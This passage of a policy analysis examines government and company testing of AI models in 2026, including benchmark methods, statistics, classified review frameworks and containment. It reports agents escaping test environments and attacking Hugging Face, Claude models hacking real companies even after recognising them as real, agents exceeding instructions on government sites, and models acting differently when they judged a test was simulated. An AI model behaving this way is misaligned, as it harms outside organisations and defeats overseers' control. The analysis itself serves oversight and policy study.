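CAISI's next report on DeepSeek included more that outsiders could check. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, released on 1 May 2026, estimated that the company's new model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months.

CAISI tried to rule out some obvious explanations for the difference. It committed to a set of benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It ran the model with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science test to check its setup. It also included two benchmarks whose questions were not public, which reduced the chance that a model had seen the answers during training.

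The table shows six of the nine benchmarks, with the percentage of tasks each model solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025, mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench, software (not public) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract reasoning (semi-private) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
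| CTF-Archive-Diamond, cybersecurity | 71 | 46 | 32 |

DeepSeek was close to the American models on the first three tests and far behind on the others. Familiarity with public questions may partly explain this. But DeepSeek also did poorly on the cybersecurity benchmark, which drew on challenges from an Arizona State University training platform. Another explanation is that the science and mathematics tests had become too easy to separate the best models, which all scored at least 90 per cent.

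To combine the results, CAISI used a statistical method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI converted ability into a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

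The combined score gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. An official worried about cyberattacks should therefore look separately at the cyber score, which is one of the less certain scores. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's cyber score of 32 per cent from only part of the benchmark. It also limited how much computing power each model could use on a task, and a determined attacker might use more.

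In 2025 CAISI reported that an American model could match DeepSeek's best model for 35 per cent less on average. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks. That result did not suit the Commerce Secretary's message, and CAISI's willingness to publish it makes the rest of the 2026 report more credible.

However, the May report gives no new figures for jailbreaking or hijacking, the most serious weaknesses from September. A business that had avoided DeepSeek because of the 94 per cent figure could not tell from it whether the new model was any safer.

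The eight-month gap gives officials a rough idea of how long they have to prepare before a Chinese model matches what the best American ones can do now. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated that open-weight models from any country trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten in 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79*. The British figure is more relevant to someone protecting a hospital or a power grid, because it concerns cyber ability alone and models that criminals can download.

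### Access and publication

CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 on rented computers without the company's cooperation, but it needed agreements with developers to test unreleased American models. It had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024, which it later renegotiated, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The new agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release. If it finds a problem before release, the developer can still repair a safeguard or delay the launch. But CAISI depends on the companies for this early access, and they may object to publication of its findings.

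The agreements changed who could see a model. But Axios attributes the new terms to the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, not to a particular test result, so the agreements are weak evidence that anyone had acted on CAISI's findings.

One legislator, Senator Ted Budd, did use the DeepSeek reports in a policy argument. He wrote to two White House officials on 26 June 2026, after press reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its results. He cited both evaluations and argued that the security findings helped developers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. He asked the administration to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

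Budd's letter and Lutnick's statement show that the reports had reached Congress and the Cabinet, but neither man announced a new rule or budget because of them. Some businesses may have stopped using DeepSeek, but NIST's figures showed that downloads of the company's models rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025. DeepSeek could repair its models, but CAISI had no authority over the company, and nobody could recall copies already downloaded. Senior officials read the reports, but praise and citations fixed none of the weaknesses, so "ignored" is the closest heading for these reports too.

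## How testing a model differs from testing a network

After a red team breaks into a network, the owner can close the route it used, but CAISI's measurements of how well DeepSeek's models could hack did not identify a route to close. The best network-testing practices still apply to models, including recording the test conditions, making someone responsible for each finding and retesting after repairs. But officials have to interpret a model's results differently, and since 2026 they have also had to worry that the test itself might harm someone.

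Methods for testing AI models are still new. Government institutes from nine countries and the EU completed their first joint guidance on testing in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Effort and elicitation

A red team that fails to break into a network may have run out of time, as one Pentagon team had only 41 hours to test a weapon. With a model, the result also depends on elicitation, which includes how many attempts the testers allow, so a low score may come from a weak model or from weak testing.

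AI companies say they intend to test models in a way that does not underestimate what the models can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists this practice as "full elicitation". An outsider can check whether a company has followed it only if the company also discloses the tools, the computing budget and the number of attempts.

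The number of attempts alone can transform a result. If a model has probability p of completing an attack in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 99 per cent chance in 100. A tester who publishes the average will report 5 per cent, but the 99 per cent figure will matter more to an attacker who can see when an attack has worked and can keep trying.

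Efforts to bring out a model's full ability can make a test riskier. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company ran capability tests without the monitoring and filters that normally prevent misuse of its Claude models. This improves the measurement but removes a layer of defence if something goes wrong.

### What a failed test can rule out

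Suppose that a model attempts an attack n times and always fails. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Any higher success rate would have produced at least one success more than 95 per cent of the time.

| Independent attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
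|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For larger tests, dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

At a rate of three per cent, another 100 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one success. A model that has failed 100 times could therefore still be useful to an attacker willing to try another 100.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. If the testers forgot to connect a necessary tool, the model will fail every time for the same reason. Repeated attempts at one task also reveal little about other tasks. Statisticians sometimes adjust for this by estimating an effective number of attempts,

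n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of attempts at each task and ρ measures how similar their results tend to be, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. If testers make ten attempts at each of ten tasks and ρ is 0.5, their 100 attempts are worth about 18. The upper bound rises from 3 per cent to roughly 15. When every attempt has failed, the testers cannot estimate ρ from the results, so they have to judge it from how alike the tasks and tools were.

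Anthropic's review of its own cybersecurity tests shows that serious incidents can be rare overall but clustered. Among 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, the company found six in which a model broke into real organisations' systems or caused such a break-in, or about one in 23,500. A random check of 1,000 of those runs would have had only a 4 per cent chance of finding any of the six. But four of the six came from a single test, in which the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, so the rate in that test was probably far higher than the average.

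### A capability is not a flaw

California's red teams found faults in voting machines by breaking into them. A model's ability to break into a voting machine is not a fault in the same sense, because the machine's manufacturer could use that ability to find and repair weaknesses. The model's developer could try to remove the ability through training, but this would probably also make the model worse at ordinary programming.

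The closest precedent is Aurora, where it was up to about 1,800 owners, operators and users of the grid to take precautions. A model's hacking ability concerns even more organisations, because it may work against any network with the kinds of weakness the model can find.

Developers therefore respond to a high capability score mainly by adding safeguards or delaying release. OpenAI promised in its *Preparedness Framework* not to release a model with "High" capability until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. For "Critical" capability, it also required safeguards during development, even if it had no plans to release the model. An internal group recommends the safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice. By November 2026 OpenAI had rated both of its GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity, according to a summary accompanying EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model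 safeguards after security incident*.

The same score can imply very different levels of danger, depending on who can use the model. A model that only vetted defenders can use may make networks safer overall. If the developer releases it to everyone, the danger depends largely on how well its safeguards work, and thieves who copy the model may be able to remove those safeguards. A report to ministers should therefore state the score, who can use the model, and what protections are in place.

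### How an uplift study works

A capability test also does not show how much a model would help a particular group of attackers. On 24 November 2026, NIST published a draft guide to measuring this, SP 2400-801, which is open for comment until 22 February. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where US agencies previously wrote "AI". CAISI has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

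An uplift study can follow the design of a medical trial. Researchers recruit people about as skilled as the attackers they are worried about, and randomly assign them to work with or without the model. Both groups get the same task, the same time and ordinary resources such as a search engine. Graders then score the work without knowing who had the model. Without random assignment, the better programmers might choose to use the model, and the researchers could mistake their skill for uplift.

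A study measures what AI adds if its comparison group may not use any AI, and what the new model adds if the group may use an older model that anyone can download. A government deciding whether to restrict a single new model needs the second comparison, because attackers will still have the older model.

Small studies produce imprecise estimates. If 9 of 20 people complete a task with the model and 4 of 20 without it, the difference is 25 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −3 to 53, so the model might have no effect or a very large one. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 16 and 34 points. But recruiting 400 suitable people takes time, and a newer model may come out before the study ends.

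Researchers can't ask volunteers to attack a real hospital, so they need a substitute, which may be easier or harder to break into. Uplift also measures only how much a model helps a person who wants to carry out an attack, not the risk that an agent will attack someone without being asked, as happened in 2026.

### Short shelf life and leaked questions

A test result describes one version of a model, and even two versions from the same training run can behave differently. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training. In one scenario, a late version sided with the program grading it over the developer's preferences 87 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for an earlier version. Apollo had given the versions extra training for the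 experiment, so these percentages do not describe a product that people used.

Apollo argues that outside testers should examine models during training as well as just before release. It expects some of the most worrying behaviour to appear partway through training and then become hard to detect, because later training may hide it without removing the cause. Testing during training would require companies to share far more than they usually do, including training data and records of how they responded to warning signs.

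A model can also score too high because it has already seen the questions. According to MINT Research, Xu and colleagues examined 31 language models on mathematical reasoning and found "substantial instances" of misused test material. A January 2026 study by Schaeffer and colleagues found that leaked questions raised scores on tests in which models write out their answers.

Network testers face a version of this problem too, so the Pentagon makes organisations unblock a red team's internet addresses after a test. Model testers usually address it by keeping some questions private. In July 2026 NIST announced a testing platform that would grade models on "exclusive data" (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

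### Keeping questions from the developer

An outside tester's private questions may not stay private once testing begins, because the tester usually sends them to the developer's computers, where the developer can read them. To run the model on its own computers instead, the tester would need the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers almost never hand over the weights of a leading model.

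In summer 2026, Google and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tried a method that protected both sides. They used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The design works as follows:

1. The two sides agree on the code that will run. Each can hide passages containing trade secrets, but a program checks that the hidden passages have no way to send data out.
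2. The hardware produces evidence that the enclave is running the approved code.
3. The developer's weights and the tester's encrypted questions enter the enclave, and the model answers.
4. Only the tester can decrypt and grade the answers.

AVERI used the method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions about harmful content, so government testers can use the method too.

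The pilot did not fully match the design. Google could not open all of its code to inspection, and its own services helped to verify what the enclave was running, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The model was also small enough to fit on a single processor. The extra computing cost was under 5 per cent, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. That work may be a greater obstacle for a government that wants to test every new model within weeks.

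AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a score. But a tester can keep its questions secret and still publish the result, as DISA did with its success rates.

### Models that recognise a test

A no-notice exercise works because defenders don't know they are being tested. Testers may find it harder to hide a test from an AI model. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and that reasoning sometimes includes a judgement about whether the situation is real.

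After a Claude model attacked real systems during a test, Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation for two newer models. Both took harmful actions much less often than the original model, but still at rates the company found concerning. Before every harmful action, the model had stated that its surroundings were simulated.

This could mean that the newer models would behave better in the real world. It could also mean that they were responding to being tested, in which case the test is a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic was cautious about generalising for that reason.

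A model can also make the opposite mistake. In the original incident, the model was on the real internet but concluded in its reasoning that the environment was staged, citing the date, 2026, as proof. A test can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use if the model believes nothing is real, or safer if it behaves well only when it detects a test. Testers should examine the model's written reasoning as well as the outcomes, although the reasoning may not mention everything that influenced the model.

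### The 2026 containment incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents had found a way out and hundreds had joined a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had discovered the attack on 20 July. It paused training for about two weeks and announced better security and monitoring on 18 August.

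The disclosure led Anthropic to begin searching its own records on 23 July. It stopped all cyber tests that day and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden information. The model was told that the environment was simulated and had no internet access. The environment did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran it.

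| Model | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, taking login details and reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data | Its reasoning identified the system as real in all four runs, but it continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a harmful software package that 15 real systems ran, then used a security company's stolen login details to go further | Its reasoning considered that this might be the real internet, then concluded that it was a simulation |
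| Internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Its reasoning eventually concluded that the target was real, and it stopped |

The organisations had not noticed the break-ins, just as most of DISA's targets in the 1990s did not notice theirs. Meta also reported that models had reached real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

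Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure to train the models properly. The open internet connection supports this view, and the company distinguishes its case from OpenAI's, in which the models exploited a new flaw to escape. But the open connection does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued after identifying a real target. Anthropic itself said that Mythos 5's behaviour fell short, whatever the model had concluded about its surroundings. It is encouraging that the newest model stopped, but three different incidents are not enough evidence that newer models are safer.

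OpenAI's August improvements got an unplanned retest on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The July escape had involved an unknown software flaw and this one involved a configuration error, so closing the first route had not been enough to contain the agents.

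EconoTimes reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the decision hours after a disclosure on 25 September. Both could be right if OpenAI stopped some work immediately and announced a broader pause later.

That disclosure was about agents that went beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. In one case, agents found keys to Department of Education data but collected only public information. In another, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The harm seems to have been small.

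By November, OpenAI was training its research models without live internet access and using teams of models to look for ways out of their own containment. It said it could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI can use these teams to retest its repairs regularly, but a failure to escape has the same statistical limits as any other test that finds no flaw.

Outsiders have examined only part of what happened. METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents in the Hugging Face attack had communicated. The scope they agreed with the company excluded how the behaviour arose in training. Yet OpenAI's own analysis had found that complex cheating became more frequent during an earlier training run, and the company said the training then reinforced it. A bank tested under CBEST would need its regulator's agreement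 to narrow a test in this way.

### Rules of engagement

Human red teams work under rules of engagement, which set out what they may attack and when, and who can stop them. Even the attackers in Eligible Receiver 97 had to obey the law.

Anthropic gave its models a goal but no limits on where to look for the hidden information. It later acknowledged that clearer instructions about which systems were in scope might have prevented the attacks. Mythos 5 needed a new email account and a source of money to win a simulated contest. A human tester would probably have found that odd and could have telephoned the organiser. People can also lose their jobs or be prosecuted if they attack the wrong company.

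Written rules are therefore less reliable for an agent than for a person, so testers also need technical limits. Kok Tin Gan, who heads the security firm NyxLab, recommended in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that companies control what an agent can use and which of its actions need approval. It is easiest to require approval for a few consequential actions, such as contacting a system outside the test. If a person had to approve every step, the testers would not learn what the agent could do alone.

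In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. The practices include checking that monitors work, preserving evidence, verifying containment before restarting an agent, and notifying the government and the people affected. The guidance applies when an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that break the operator's "explicit or implicit" limits. Covering implicit limits is useful because Anthropic had never explicitly told its models to leave real companies alone.

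These practices resemble the rules for human red teams, but they are voluntary. The Pentagon requires its red teams to be certified and accredited.

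## Since June 2026: classified AI tests in the United States

The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA recommended in October 2026 are voluntary. The US government's system for testing advanced models before release is also voluntary, but most of its details are secret.

President Trump created the system with Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. A week later, the press reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. CAISI appears to have published only one evaluation of a named model since then, and that model was Chinese.

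### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 of the White House order gave officials 60 days to design a classified test and a voluntary procedure for using it. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA led the work. The order required them only to consult NIST, whose centre had run the government's public evaluations.

The test measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The wording leaves some doubt about who sets the threshold. The lead agencies are to determine it, but "such a determination" belongs to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, CISA and others. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O'Brien take this to mean that the director decides which models are covered. The Federation of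 American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes that the director both sets the standard and applies it.

The voluntary procedure has three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is covered.
2. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
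3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore end when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public gets it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

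Agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Nobody has a right to see one, and the order does not name the official who decides what is appropriate. It also bars officials from using section 3 to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

A developer could apparently release a model over the government's objections, but it might face consequences. On 12 June, before the classified tests could have begun, the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two Claude models. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently warned officials about a loophole in the models' safeguards. After this episode, developers may not regard the government's advice as entirely voluntary.

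The order does not set out what should happen after a worrying result. Theo Bearman, an institute researcher quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, wanted the final procedure to include clear expectations for how companies would act on findings before releasing a model more widely. British banks must agree a repair plan with their supervisor after a CBEST test, but no public document requires AI developers to do anything similar.

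A separate clearinghouse, led by the Treasury under section 2 of the order, coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms that they are real and helps distribute patches. The order provided no new money for the tests or the clearinghouse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested clearinghouse funds for the 2027 financial year.

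### The halt to publication

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a 9 June Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. The order did not require this pause. It made one set of cyber tests classified and did not mention CAISI's work on jailbreaking, hijacked agents or political bias.

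Senator Ted Budd's letter of 26 June defended CAISI's publications without attacking the classified programme. Budd argued that open findings help outside researchers and companies build better tests of their own. He also supported the NSA's involvement and wanted the agency to work with CAISI, according to the text released by his office.

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that officials had regarded the appointment as interim from the start and expected to name a successor within weeks. The resignation is therefore weak evidence that Fall was protesting against the halt. But the centre still had no permanent leader on 8 November, when *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) said that the centre had stopped publishing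 its research and that its staff were reporting to the White House.

### One named model

The halt was partial. On 23 July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

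One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can write a complete working attack when given a known software flaw. To measure the American models' full ability, the testers switched off system-level safeguards that the public versions have. NIST called the results preliminary because the testers used only a few benchmarks and Kimi K3's hosting limited what they could run.

The report did not name the American models. CAISI had named them in its May report on DeepSeek, where the two scored 25 points apart on the cyber test, a gap that an average would have hidden. A hospital deciding which attacks to prepare for needs to know about the strongest model that criminals can use, and it cannot learn this from an average of unnamed models.

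The centre, now called CAISSI, has since helped to produce methods and tests rather than verdicts on particular models. Its main publication in November was the draft guide to measuring uplift, which NIST opened for comment. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from the partnership it began with the centre in 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem as a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes.

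Scale tested about 30 advanced models on DualChem. The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Scale also hoped to learn how much a novice gains from a model, which accuracy scores alone cannot show.

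Evaluations of named models have therefore not fully resumed. Officials made an exception with the Kimi report, which covers a Chinese model they tested jointly with an ally. If they publish only results that favour American companies, the series as a whole could be misleading even when each report is accurate.

### A framework that companies had to remember

The White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the final version with a larger group of companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials did not plan to release it, and it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing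 AI models remains hidden* (2026).

What the public knows comes mostly from people who attended. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a report of 4 August, gives the fullest account:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a risk to national security. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.
- Open models are outside the framework, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
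- During the 30-day review, developers store the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. Testing a near-final model makes the results more likely to apply to the released product, but it leaves less time for repairs and does little about models that a company uses only internally. Joe O'Brien, writing with Rosen, wanted the NSA to include internal models because companies often use their most capable ones for a long time before releasing them.

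The incidents of summer 2026 support O'Brien's concern, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The framework has no procedure for reporting such incidents publicly, according to a second Axios article, published on 9 September (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). People involved also said they still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models. Officials had not let them copy or photograph the final text, so companies were working largely from memory.

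Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch was choosing, without oversight from Congress, which companies could release products and which customers could have them. That claim goes further than the text of the order, which forbids compulsory approval, but nobody outside the process can check whether the framework stays within that limit in practice.

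The first release was 132 pages, with nearly everything of substance blacked out, as Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described. On 30 October the government withheld the rest of what it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the official list:

| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds |
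|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and internal deliberation or legal advice |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation or legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and commercial confidentiality |

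According to the list, the messages named partners whom the government had cleared to use "a covered model" before its release, so officials had presumably treated at least one model as covered. The earliest message came five weeks before the date on the framework, which suggests that the government began choosing partners before it finished the rules.

According to the government's letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, which is not the standard for any of the three classification levels. Companies had marked up a draft, and officials had presented the final text to industry staff, so it is also hard to see why all seven pages would be so dangerous. The final version may contain something that the draft did not, or the staff who saw it may have held security clearances. No court is known to have ruled on the government's reasons.

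### Why a government might keep AI results secret

The case for secrecy is stronger for these tests than for tests of an ordinary network. A model's hacking ability cannot be patched like a network flaw, so a detailed account of what the model does best, which tools it needs and how many attempts it takes would stay useful to criminals for as long as they could get the model.

A capability test can also produce immediately dangerous information. If a model finds unknown flaws in real software during a test, the testers' records contain working attacks. The cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies reported to the US government in autumn 2026 are a similar case.

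Publishing a test can also ruin it. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, becoming better at those questions than at the underlying task. Scale sells testing services, so it gains when governments want new private tests, but the research on leaked questions supports Fenkell's point. If a threshold were published, a developer could avoid a review by adjusting its model to score just below it.

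The NSA may also have information about foreign hackers and American military networks that would make a test more realistic but that it could not use in public. Companies may be more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they trust the government to keep information about it secret.

These are strong reasons for hiding the questions, the methods and any working attacks, but weaker reasons for hiding every score. CAISI used some private benchmarks to evaluate Kimi K3 and still published a result. A ranking might help some criminals choose a model, but they can also try released models themselves, while a small hospital can't test thirty models to find out what threats it faces.

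### What secrecy costs

Outsiders cannot correct a test that they cannot see, as a stranger on a mailing list could with DISA's published figures in 1996.

A secret threshold also leaves room for ordinary sampling error. Suppose the NSA covers any model that solves at least half of its tasks, and a model solves 48 out of 100. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 38 to 58 per cent, so the true rate could easily be above the threshold. With 400 tasks and the same success rate, the interval would be about 43 to 53 per cent, which still includes the threshold. An outside statistician would want to know how many tasks the NSA used and how it handles close results. The agency could disclose both without revealing the tasks.

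Companies and allies also lose a shared baseline. The European Union declined to comment to Axios on whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner, and Britain did not reply. Britain's institute, AISI, has continued to publish. It released cyber results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, covering individual skills and long attacks on simulated networks. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can repeat much of the work. That makes them easier to discuss openly than an unreleased American model but also harder to control, and the British evidently thought publishing was worth the risk.

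The secrecy may favour large companies over small ones. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that groups from both left and right wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Since the framework excludes open models, those developers may have little to comply with. A new company building a closed model is worse off, because it might not know to ask for a review.

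The Federation of American Scientists is most concerned that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, which leaves nobody with the expertise to catch its errors. A model that is good at hacking could also help the NSA's intelligence work. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA may therefore want to use the models it is supposed to judge. This does not mean it will judge them badly, but someone else should be able to check its judgments.

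The same briefing points out that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give attackers an attractive target. Secrecy does not remove this danger and could make a theft harder for outsiders to discover.

### Independent assessors

The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres. It suggests MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the department. Their government agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI companies. The assessors would examine the evidence, and the agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do under the federal programme for approving cloud services.

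This resembles the independent group that George Smith wanted in 1998. Unlike the public, assessors with clearances could see the actual tasks and the threshold.

The proposal is less convincing on the assessors' independence. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which also pays for much of these centres' work and would appoint the assessors. The assessors would have no financial reason to please an AI company but some reason not to embarrass the NSA. It would help if they also reported to a second body, such as GAO or a congressional committee. They would also need the right to publish whether they agreed with the agency, even if their reasons remained classified.

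Another layer of review would also use up part of the 30 days, and Bearman warned that outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short periods companies allowed them. The assessors could avoid most of the delay by checking the test itself once or twice a year and examining only disputed decisions about individual models.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The government withheld its messages about partners partly because the names came from companies' confidential customer lists. That may justify withholding the names, but it doesn't justify withholding the criteria for choosing partners.

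### A filter for nuclear questions

An earlier project shows how a company can use secret knowledge without publishing it. In 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. In August 2025, the NNSA and Anthropic announced a filter designed to separate dangerous conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy.

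Because the government could not give Anthropic its knowledge of how to build a nuclear bomb, NNSA specialists wrote a list of warning signs that they could share with the company's engineers. Anthropic built a filter from the list and tested it on artificial conversations. The specialists checked whether the filter had sorted them as they would have, and the company made changes. Anthropic reported that the filter classified most of the test conversations correctly, and began using it on real ones.

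Test scores for such a filter need careful reading because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose 10 conversations in a million are dangerous, and a filter catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in a thousand. It will flag about 1,000 harmless conversations and nine or ten dangerous ones, so only about one alarm in 100 will be real. A small test can't show that false alarms are this rare. A filter that wrongly flags none of 100 harmless conversations could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 3 per cent, or 30,000 in every million.

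The filter protects only the services on which Anthropic runs it, not models that people can download. A government with its own nuclear scientists also may not need a chatbot's help. Still, the project counts as "acted on directly", because Anthropic changed its product without waiting for an attack. The people who held the secret turned it into something the company could use, and the company had the authority and the engineers to act. The utilities in the Aurora case had asked for that kind of help in 2007 and mostly received a general advisory.

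The same approach would be harder with a hacking test, because security staff ask models to find software flaws every day, while few people have an innocent reason to ask for a bomb design. A filter strict enough to stop every attacker would also block many defenders, which is one reason to give trusted partners early access.

### What needs protecting

The order treats the benchmarking process as a single classified thing, but its parts carry different risks.

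| Information | Reasonable treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
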